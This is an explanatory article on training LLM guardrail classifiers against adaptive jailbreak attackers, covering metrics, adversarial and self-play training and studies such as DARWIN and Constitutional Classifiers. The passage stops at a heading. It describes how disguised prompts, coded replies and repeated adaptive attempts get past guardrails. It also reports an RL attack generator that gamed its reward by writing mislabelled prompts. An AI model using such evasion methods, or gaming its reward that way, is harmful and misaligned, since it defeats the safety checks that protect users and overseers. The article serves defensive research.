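# Training guardrail models against adaptive attackers and on their hardest cases

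## What is a guardrail model, and what does it mean to harden one?

A guardrail model is a classifier that screens the text going into a large language model, the text coming out of it, or both, and labels each piece harmful or harmless. It has its own weights and runs alongside the chat model or agent it protects, called the protected model. If it flags a prompt, the system refuses before the protected model processes it. If it flags a reply, the user gets a stock refusal instead.

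Companies add guardrails because the protected model's own safety training often fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. Jailbreaks get past guardrails too. Hardening a guardrail means training it to catch more of these disguised requests without blocking more harmless requests. Researchers have tried training the guardrail against an attacker that keeps adapting to it, and choosing or ordering its training cases by how often the current version gets them wrong.

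*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them by whether they act on the prompt, on the protected model's internal activity while it computes, or on the finished reply. Most customers of a commercial model can't read its internal activity, so the typical guardrail works on text alone.

It is usually a language model itself. The researchers behind *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) used a typical set-up, in which the guardrail receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the categories violated. The French company Mistral describes a leaner design in *Shieldstral* (2026). Its 3-billion-parameter guardrail takes in an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes/no question (does this content promote violence?) and the content. The software then reads off the model's raw scores for the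 words "yes" and "no" and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Anything above 0.5 counts as a violation. An operator can move that threshold without retraining anything.

A guardrail's effectiveness also depends on how much of the conversation it receives. Anthropic used to run one classifier on prompts and another on replies. Attackers evaded both by having the protected model answer in coded language, which looks harmless to a classifier that receives only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt while the protected model is still writing. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000. That is about half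 the rate, though two cases are too few to give a reliable ratio.

### Why the guardrail is small and separate

A guardrail checks every request, so it adds to the computing cost of each one. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give 0.6 to 9 billion parameters as a typical range; the guardrail they keep updated for the security firm Sangfor has 1.7 billion. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues reduced costs partly by putting a cheaper classifier first, which passes about 10% of the traffic on to a more expensive one. The first classifier can be set to flag requests more readily, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

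The better argument for a separate model is probably that a company can fix it faster. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a frontier model is so slow and expensive that its safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months, whereas a company can update a separate classifier far more often. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that one guardrail can protect several models without changing their weights, which avoids the loss of ability that safety fine-tuning can cause.

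### Measuring a guardrail

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that get through, which for a guardrail on its own means the ones it labels harmless. If each harmful prompt gets one try, the attack success rate is just 100% minus recall. (Wang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for attacks that pass the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer from the protected model. That number can be much lower, because the protected model may refuse on its own.)

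The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail flags. Over-blocking is the broader word for stopping harmless requests, whether a guardrail flags them or the protected model refuses them. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and F1 combines precision and recall into one figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

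Suppose a guardrail scores 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Setting | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Recall | Attack success rate | False positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold 0.5 | 800 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 2% | 87.9% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 950 | 150 | 95% | 5% | 15% | 90.5% |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 66.7% |
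| Retrained, threshold set for 2% false positives | 900 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 2% | 93.8% |

The first three rows describe the same guardrail with the same weights. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the attack success rate to a quarter but raises over-blocking from 2% to 15%. A researcher who reported only the first change could present it as a large gain in robustness. Changing only the threshold moves recall and over-blocking in the same direction, or leaves one of them unchanged, so a gain in recall alone is little evidence that a guardrail has improved. The retrained guardrail in the last row has lower recall than the 0.2 setting, but it is the only improvement in the table because it catches more than the original guardrail does at the same over-blocking rate.

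F1 can also mislead, because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised F1 because half the test set is harmful, so the 150 extra catches outweighed the 130 extra false alarms. Real traffic is mostly harmless. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the 0.2 setting flags 950 harmful prompts and 149,850 harmless ones in every million.

This is why careful comparisons fix the false positive rate before measuring how well each system detects attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, before testing the systems against attackers. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. Piet and colleagues hold false positives at 1%. At that rate, PromptGuard, a small open detector from Meta, misses 13.1% of jailbreaks,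 while a detector they retrained continuously misses 0.2%.

Users notice over-blocking quickly. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5's filters sent 8 to 9% of tasks to a weaker model, and a medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work is full of the word "nuclear". Guardrails can also block too little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrails and found that the LlamaGuard models passed 97 to 99% of harmless prompts but caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful ones.

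### How developers train a guardrail

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model a prompt and its correct label, then adjust the weights to make that label more probable. They do this by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when the guardrail gave the correct label 90% and about 2.3 when it gave it 10%, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. Mistral trained its guardrail this way on a pool of roughly 54 million examples.

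Reinforcement learning from sampled answers suits guardrails that write out reasoning before the verdict. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one (for example, 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't). Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely, without anyone having to write example reasoning for the model to copy.

A common version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer's score with the average for its group and scales the difference by the spread of scores. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, and the update makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes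 nothing. A case that the model always gets wrong therefore doesn't help train it until the model sometimes gets it right.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training loop. The standard statement comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two levels:

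$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L the loss. The attacker works on the inner level, looking for the change δ to each image, within an allowed set S, that raises the loss most. The classifier's developer works on the outer level, adjusting θ to lower the loss on those altered images. The attacker then searches again, because the worst change for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

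This formulation is appealing because it guarantees that if the loss stays small for every change in S, no attack in S works. But the guarantee depends on actually finding the worst change, and it doesn't cover changes outside S. For images, Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that their search came close to the worst change. They started a gradient search from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the searches all ended at similar loss values, so a much worse change probably did not exist, though they could not rule it out. Even so, the network they trained this way on small colour photographs got only 46% right against their strongest attacks.

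For a text guardrail, x is a prompt, and the attacker replaces it with a disguised version:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x} \in D(x)} L(\theta,\, \tilde{x},\, y)\Big]$$

The set D(x) contains the rewrites of x that keep its intent, and most of the difficulty comes from defining this set. For images, S can be a limit on how much each pixel may change, and a picture within the limit still shows the same thing. There is no comparable measure of how much a sentence can change and still keep its intent. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists this as one of two obstacles to attacking text models. The other is that words are discrete, so an attacker has no gradient to follow from one sentence to a slightly more effective one.

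Qi and colleagues limit the attacker with a check that returns 1 if the disguised prompt preserves the original harmful intent and 0 if it doesn't. Only disguises that score 1 count as attacks. Without this check, the attacker could succeed by weakening the request until it was harmless. The guardrail would then train on harmless text labelled harmful, which would probably teach it to block too much. The same formula covers harmless prompts, for which the worst disguise is the one that makes the guardrail raise a false alarm. Qi and colleagues train on disguised prompts of both kinds.

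Disguising a request can also make the protected model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attack that gets past the guardrail is less of a threat if the model's answers are then too poor to help the attacker, although the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

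Another difficulty is the size of the search. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, calculate that an attacker who only swaps words for synonyms can make (M+1)^N − 1 altered texts from N words with M substitutes each. Twenty words with eight synonyms each give about 12 billion billion. Jailbreaks rewrite whole prompts, so they have even more possibilities. A heuristic search can need to run the classifier tens of thousands of times to produce one adversarial example. To limit the computation, Yoo and Qi, who worked with ordinary text classifiers such as film-review raters, attacked only 20% of the training set once per pass through the data.

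Another method is to alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reviews this method for protected models. Embeddings are continuous, so gradients can be used to choose the changes, which reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. However, an altered embedding may not match any sentence that a person could type.

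In practice, nobody solves the inner problem for text. The guardrail trains on the worst disguise that a particular attacker found with a particular budget, so the image researchers' guarantee does not carry over. Tests are needed to find out whether the training helped.

### Four kinds of "unseen"

Papers on guardrails routinely report results on "unseen" attacks, but they use "unseen" to mean at least four different things. An attack family here is a group of attacks that disguise a request in the same general way, such as by role-play or encoding.

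1. New prompts from a known source. The researchers split one collection of attacks, train on one part and test on the other. The wording is new and the tricks are not. Passing says little about robustness, though even fresh wording can hurt: Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 that Young had newly written, a comparison muddied by the fact that nearly all of the new ones were harmful and that some may count as new families.

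2. A new attack family. The researchers keep every example of some way of disguising requests out of training. It takes care to do this properly. Yoo and Qi found that training on one word-substitution attack also lowered the success of another, which is a real result about a new method, but both methods swap words, so the family was the same. For Anthropic's first classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports good results on a held-out set that included entirely new jailbreaks. The set also contained attempts designed to beat guarded systems, so a score on the whole set can't isolate the effect of a new family.

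3. Attacks that appeared later. Here the calendar does the splitting, which makes it harder to leak test attacks into training by accident. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month record of jailbreaks and harmless chats from 2023 and then left it alone. Its misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They assumed attackers who were not trying to beat the detector, so this is the drift that a guardrail faces when nobody is aiming at it.

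4. Attacks adapted to this guardrail. The attacker can query the defence under test, watch what fails and try again. The disguise may well come from an old family; what is new is that somebody fitted it to this target. The sharpest warning comes from a protected model, Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained to ignore prompt injections (instructions hidden in the emails or web pages that an agent reads). Fixed attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, put the figure for the strongest adaptive attacks above 95%.

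A result against an adaptive attacker also needs to state how many attempts the attacker was allowed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than that. Chen and colleagues allow up to 800 attempts per task in their main test, and a guardrail's attack success rate after 800 attempts is not comparable to its rate after one.

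## How does a guardrail train against an attacker that adapts to it?

In early versions of this training, people played the attacker. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with an offensive-message classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try, so they could work out its weak spots. After collecting 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, the researchers retrained it on those messages and all the older data, then started the next round against the new version.

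Over three rounds, the workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. This added requirement had little effect on the scores, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original.

The score could also fall just because more training data helps. To check, Dinan and colleagues collected the same number of offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and trained a control classifier on them. The table gives F1 for the offensive class, in percent.

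| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 attacks | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros occur because a message was collected only if the classifiers in use at the time had missed it. Most of the high scores are less impressive than they look, because each classifier had trained on other messages from the same round. The most informative score is probably the 32.1, which the round 1 classifier got on round 3 messages. It had not trained on any messages from that round, and the round 3 workers weren't attacking it. A control trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 12.3 on those messages. Training on successful attacks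 therefore helped against later attacks, but only to a limited extent, and the test had only about 100 offensive messages per round.

The bottom row shows that precision on ordinary Wikipedia comments fell from 85% to 71% between the original and the final classifier, while recall rose from 82% to 86%. The workers had only looked for offensive messages that the classifier missed, not harmless ones it wrongly flagged, so nothing in the new data counteracted over-blocking.

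*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) dealt with that problem in a hate-speech detector built the same way. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators wrote about 41,000 entries, trying to make the model miss hate speech and flag harmless text. From the second round on, they made half the entries by slightly editing other entries so that the correct label flipped, for example by replacing the group under attack with the local council. A classifier that had only learned to react to certain words would get one entry in each pair wrong.

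The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, then to 27.8% and 27.7%. The classifier may still have been improving when the rate levelled off, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling it. On HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech detectors, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. Over-blocking increased at first and then fell. The second classifier handled 91% of the hateful HateCheck entries correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, while the fourth reached 95% and 93%. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck isn't fully independent of their data, because they had pointed annotators at weaknesses similar to the ones it tests.

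They also found a problem that matters for any loop with few attackers. The classifier had partly learned the habits of particular annotators, so its performance dropped substantially when they tested it on the work of annotators they had held out of training. After that, they made sure that about half of each test set came from held-out annotators.

### Letting a language model write the attacks

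Human attackers are slow and expensive. Vidgen and colleagues needed four months, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties to people who attacked a prototype of its classifiers. A language model can write thousands of attacks in an afternoon.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's first generation, describes a simple way to generate new attacks. The researchers take a model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, give it a description of a known jailbreak technique and a forbidden question, and ask it to write an attack. For long or multi-message attacks, the model first writes a template and further calls fill it in. The researchers add the attacks to a larger pool of synthetic questions and answers, many of which they also translate, paraphrase or otherwise alter without changing the meaning. Using more kinds of alteration generally improved the classifiers.

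To test the classifiers, the researchers built a held-out set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques and alterations that weren't in the training data. The guarded system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same chat model without classifiers. This result may slightly overstate the classifiers' performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds for the best detection on their collection of jailbreak attempts, which seems to include the held-out set.

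A list of known attack techniques guides what goes into this data. The current classifier's mistakes influence the data mainly when people find them, and even then retraining isn't always the answer. To stop coded replies, Cunningham and colleagues left the existing prompt classifier unchanged and gave it different input. One attack then worked on all the target questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Four such attacks had worked on the old system, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find.

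Dinan and colleagues had hit the same limit. After their third round, they let workers reply within a conversation, and the average score rose from 1.6 back up to 2.89. Workers could now write replies that were offensive only in context, but the classifier received the reply without the context. Retraining on missed examples doesn't help if the classifier lacks the information needed to classify them correctly.

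### The automated loop

An adaptive loop differs from Anthropic's method in that the current guardrail's errors decide which attacks go into training. The usual steps are:

1. Take a prompt with a known label, harmful or harmless.
2. Have an attacking model rewrite it in disguise.
3. Have a separate model check that the rewrite still asks for the same thing, so that the old label still applies.
4. Run the current guardrail on the rewrite. If it gives the wrong label, keep the rewrite. If not, try another disguise, up to some limit.
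5. Retrain the guardrail on the kept rewrites, with the original labels.
6. Let the attacker adjust to the new guardrail, and start again.

Steps 2 to 4 approximate the inner problem of adversarial training, which is to find the worst disguise, and step 5 is the outer problem. Some teams use a similar loop to train the protected model itself, and in self-play one model is both attacker and defender. DARWIN, built by Qi and colleagues, keeps the attacker and defender apart and trains a guardrail separate from the protected model.

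### DARWIN's attacker

The attacker consists of a pool of written strategies and a small language model, Mistral 7B, that applies them. Each strategy is a reusable method for disguising a request. The pool grows from 50 strategies to 200. Some new strategies come from public sources such as technical documents and online discussions. Others come from combining or altering existing strategies, or from revising a failed one after a model has analyzed why it failed.

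A candidate strategy has to pass two tests before it joins the existing ones. First, the software compares its embedding with theirs and rejects it if the similarity is too high (about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction). Then the candidate has to succeed at least 80% of the time against a small chat model that Qi and colleagues use for testing. Because this model isn't the guardrail, the second test shows only that the strategy works as a jailbreak, not that it gets past the guardrail.

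Mistral's weights never change. Everything the attacker learns is in the pool and in a table T, where T(i, j) is the probability of trying strategy j after strategy i has failed. The new strategy is applied on top of the existing disguise, and a chain can contain up to three. After each attempt the program updates the table:

$$T(i,j) \leftarrow T(i,j) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_k T(j,k) - T(i,j)\,\big]$$

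Here r is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, α (set to 0.1) controls how fast the table changes, and γ (set to 0.5) gives some credit for leading to a strategy with a promising follow-up. The program then rescales the row so its probabilities add up to 1.

With 200 strategies and even odds, each pairing starts at a probability of 0.5%. One success raises it to about 9.5% after rescaling, while one failure lowers it only to about 0.475%. So the attacker quickly returns to strategies that worked recently and is slow to drop ones that fail. That suits a search for the current guardrail's weak spots, but it could also leave the training data with many versions of the same trick.

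Qi and colleagues keep attack strategies in a written pool, so earlier ones aren't lost. They prefer this to fine-tuning an attacking model, which they say takes a lot of resources and can make the attacker forget strategies that used to work.

### What the guardrail trains on

The guardrail starts as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a public model that already labels prompts fairly well. For each training prompt, the attacker tries up to 20 disguises, stopping when one makes the guardrail give the wrong label. The last disguise tried goes into the training set, whether or not it worked.

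Finding a disguise that flips the verdict is easier than finding the one with the highest loss, as the min-max formula requires. Any disguise that flips it has a loss of at least about 0.69, because the guardrail gave the correct label a probability below one half, and that is enough to train on. Searching longer might turn up a disguise with a much higher loss, but doing so on every prompt would take much more computation.

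A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then compares each disguised prompt with its original and drops it if the task has changed, become vague or changed its true label. The surviving prompts inherit their labels from the originals, so the guardrail's own verdicts never become training labels. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(G_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

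where CE is cross-entropy loss, G is the guardrail, x is the plain prompt, x̃ is its disguised version and y is the label they share. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, so plain and disguised prompts count equally. The second term is there to prevent the kind of slippage on ordinary text that Dinan and colleagues had measured on Wikipedia comments.

The training uses surprisingly little data. Each of the 20 rounds uses 500 examples: 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in disguise, and the same numbers in plain form. That makes 10,000 examples in all, of which 500 are harmful prompts in disguise. At 32 examples per update, training takes about 320 updates. The loop adjusts a guardrail that can already do most of the task, and how well the loop would work with a weaker starting model is an open question.

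Nine out of ten training examples are harmless, and half of the harmless ones are disguised. This matters for over-blocking, because a guardrail can learn to flag elaborate role-plays if every one in its training data is harmful. Qi and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the harmless data and measuring the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail let through. JBB-Benign is a test set of harmless requests that guardrails tend to flag, and PIQA is a set of everyday questions about how physical objects work.

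| Training data | JBB-Benign passed | PIQA passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 80.0% | 98.8% |
| Without disguised harmless prompts | 59.0% | 81.5% |
| Without any harmless prompts | 25.0% | 58.2% |

When Qi and colleagues removed this data, the guardrail's recall on harmful prompts rose, but it also flagged two out of five questions about household objects, which makes it useless. The full version still blocks a fifth of the prompts in JBB-Benign, a smaller share than any other guardrail in the comparison. YuFeng-XGuard, which has the next-best recall, blocks 41%.

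### How much the adaptation adds

Results for Qwen3Guard, the starting guardrail, show why fixed tests are not enough. It catches 98.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, when they are unmodified. But DARWIN's attacker, allowed up to 60 tries per request, got 99.7% of them past it, with an average of 2.7 tries.

Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the loop help by training several versions with the same budget and number of examples and measuring each version's average recall over nine collections of harmful prompts.

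| Version | Average recall |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard before training | 84.7% |
| Fixed dataset, written once by the 200-strategy attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, growing pool, no feedback from the current guardrail | 91.7% |
| New attacks each round, fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Full loop | 95.0% |

Almost half of the gain, 4.9 of 10.3 points, comes from the fixed dataset, which involves no adaptation. Generating new attacks against the current guardrail in each round, with the same 200 strategies, adds 2.9 points. The full loop adds another 2.5.

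In the version without feedback, the pool keeps growing, but the current guardrail's errors no longer influence which strategies join it or which ones the attacker prefers. This version does slightly worse than a fixed pool of 200 strategies, all available from the first round. So growing the pool during training doesn't seem to help much by itself, but it does help when the guardrail's mistakes guide which strategies are added.

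I'd be careful with the smaller gaps, though.

The settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much these figures would change on a second run. The comparison covers only recall, which the test with the harmless prompts showed can rise for bad reasons. About two fifths of the average gain over Qwen3Guard comes from one collection, S-Eval, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. All nine collections consist of prompts that existed beforehand, so none contains an attack written to beat this particular guardrail.

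### Attack families kept out of training

Qi and colleagues also tested the guardrail on attack families that they had excluded from the growth of the pool, the test bench and the guardrail's training. They separated the families by how the disguise works, which is stricter than separating them by wording. They applied 30 strategies from the excluded families to 100 new harmful requests, then used a similarity filter and a manual check to remove anything equivalent to the training material.

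With the full loop, the attack success rate on these prompts fell from 54% for the guardrail saved at 50 strategies to 26% for the one saved at 200. It ended at 38% without feedback from the current guardrail, and at 49% with a pool fixed at 50 strategies.

This is better evidence than the recall figures, because the guardrail can't have achieved it by memorizing the attacker's recipes. The gap between 26% and 38% is the clearest evidence that feedback helps against new families. The gap between 26% and 49% is harder to interpret because the fixed pool had a quarter as many strategies, so the difference may come from variety as much as from adaptation. A fixed pool of 200 strategies would have been the natural comparison, since it came within 2.5 points of the full loop on recall, but this test didn't include one.

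Qi and colleagues generated the test prompts once and used the same ones on every guardrail, so the families were new but the attacker wasn't adapting. The 26% is a rate per prompt, so someone who tried several such disguises on one request would get through more often. The families were new to DARWIN's training, but Qwen3Guard's original training may have included some of them. That would affect all the versions equally, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

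### Testing every attacker against every guardrail

Attacks may succeed less often in each round of this loop even if the guardrail hasn't improved overall. The attacker may have stopped finding new attacks, or the guardrail may have learned to stop recent attacks while losing its ability to stop earlier ones.

A cross-play table helps to separate changes in the attacker from changes in the guardrail. The researchers save copies of both at each stage and run every attacker against every guardrail. Comparing the saved attackers against the same guardrail shows whether the attacker improved, while comparing the saved guardrails against the same attacker shows whether the guardrail improved and whether it still stops older attacks.

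The table from Dinan and colleagues is an early form of this, with saved messages in place of saved attackers. It contains a possible case of forgetting. The round 1 classifier caught some of the round 3 attacks, but the round 2 classifier caught none, because workers had selected those messages for fooling it. Some of this is bound to happen with that kind of selection, since any two classifiers will disagree on a few cases, but it does mean that a later version isn't better on every message.

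Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven stages, from 50 strategies to 200, and tested all 49 pairings. Each attacker had 60 tries per HarmBench request and could adapt as it went. Later attackers did better against earlier guardrails. For example, the attacker from the 150-strategy stage got 84% of requests past the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage. Later guardrails were also better at stopping earlier attackers, so DARWIN doesn't appear to have forgotten much. Qi and colleagues report that each guardrail is stronger than the last but newly evolved attacks still get through, and they don't claim that the guardrail eventually wins.

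All the attackers in that table use the same small model and overlapping pools. The drop that Vidgen and colleagues saw with unfamiliar annotators is a reason to want an unrelated attacker as well.

The same kind of table can also guide the training. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, use one to choose which saved opponents to train against next, so that fixing the newest weakness doesn't reopen an old one. (Their guardrail improves by rewriting its written rules, and its weights stay fixed.)

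### Rewarding a model for writing hard cases

A team can also train the attacking model itself with reinforcement learning, instead of keeping a pool of strategies. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried this for a very small guardrail, with 300 million parameters, in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They first trained the guardrail on public data and computed its loss on every training example. They dropped the 20% with the highest loss, because they suspected many were mislabeled, and from the rest kept the examples with above-average loss. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator on these hard examples, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the guardrail on them.

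The generator then went through reinforcement learning. Its reward for each prompt it wrote was the guardrail's loss on that prompt, so it learned to write the prompts the guardrail did worst on. After each round, it wrote another batch for the guardrail to train on.

Results got worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. AUPR in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the guardrail's scores separate harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds.

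| Stage | F1 | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public data, cleaned | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus cases from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| With two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The first step lowered F1 on one test set but raised AUPR. The guardrail had therefore become better at ranking prompts, and a different threshold might have recovered much of the loss. F1 rose on the three other test sets. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, however, both F1 and AUPR were below where they had started.

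Ilin and colleagues found the reason by reading the generator's prompts. It had started to write harmless prompts when the instruction called for harmful ones, and vice versa. The labels came from the instructions, so they were often wrong. The guardrail then had a high loss even when it classified a prompt correctly, and the generator was rewarded for that loss.

An intent check is meant to block this shortcut, since making a label false is much easier than finding a good disguise. The 20% cut in the first stage was meant to remove such examples, but the reward then encouraged the generator to write more of them. DARWIN can check each disguise against an original prompt, but Apple's generator wrote its prompts from scratch, so there were no originals to check against.

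The generator also soon collapsed into repeated fragments of text when the rewards were too uniform and the training algorithm put fewer limits on how far it could drift from its starting point. Ilin and colleagues settled on a version of GRPO that penalizes drift.

Their largest gain on ToxicChat came from a separate part of the project that involved no attacker. A guardrail trained on a million synthetic prompts, made by paraphrasing and extending existing ones, reached an F1 of 0.55. When they kept only the prompts whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat messages, F1 rose to 0.77. Part of that gain must come from matching the training data to the test data, since the real messages came from ToxicChat's validation set.

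## What can go wrong when attacker and defender learn together?

DARWIN's attacker learns only through its pool of strategies and its table of probabilities. Other teams use co-training, which also trains the attacker's weights by reinforcement learning, so that attacker and defender each improve against the other's latest version. In self-play, one model plays both roles. Most of the theory concerns protected models, and in every experiment in this section the defender is a chat model that answers or refuses, rather than a classifier that labels prompts.

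Much of this work responds to a system called Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They released an earlier version in 2025, so some of the replies to it carry earlier dates. A round of training works like this:

1. The model receives a plain prompt, harmful or harmless, and an instruction to play the attacker. It rewrites a harmful prompt to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious.
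2. The same model then receives the rewritten prompt and an instruction to play the defender, and it replies. Neither role has access to the other's private reasoning.
3. A judge, the 7-billion-parameter guardrail model WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender scores for a harmless reply, and again for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts for the opposite. The attacker gets the defender's score with the sign reversed.
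5. Reinforcement learning updates the model's single set of weights for both roles.

The game is almost zero-sum. One player's gain is the other's loss, except for a bonus for following the output format and an attacker-only bonus for preserving the original prompt's intent.

### The equilibrium guarantee

The method rests on a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise its own score by changing strategy while the other player's stays the same. The theorem uses a simplified game. The reward r for a prompt x and reply y is −1 if the reply is unsafe, zero or more if it is safe, and exactly 0 if it is a refusal. The attacker (A) tries to lower the average reward and the defender (D) tries to raise it:

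$$\min_{A}\; \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A,\; y \sim D(x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\,\big]$$

Liu and colleagues claim that at a Nash equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. They prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker that sent this prompt every time would hold the defender's average to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average at equilibrium is −1.
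3. A defender that refused everything would score 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means only that the reward model scores the reply as safe. If the reward model misses some kind of harmful reply, the defender can give that reply at equilibrium without losing any reward. In practice the reward model is an existing guardrail model, so the guarantee can't be stronger than that model's judgement.

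The players also have to reach the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee they will. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, but players who keep switching to whatever beats the opponent's last move cycle through the moves and never reach it.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a rival system, points out a subtler gap in the guarantee, which holds only on average. Suppose the defender answers some prompt helpfully 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, for −1. Its average reward is 0.2. If the attacker already holds the defender to an average of 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one, so the equilibrium survives despite the unsafe replies. *MAGIC* uses a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must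 give its best reply to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. That closes the gap, but the result still depends on the judge and on reaching the equilibrium.

### What self-play achieved

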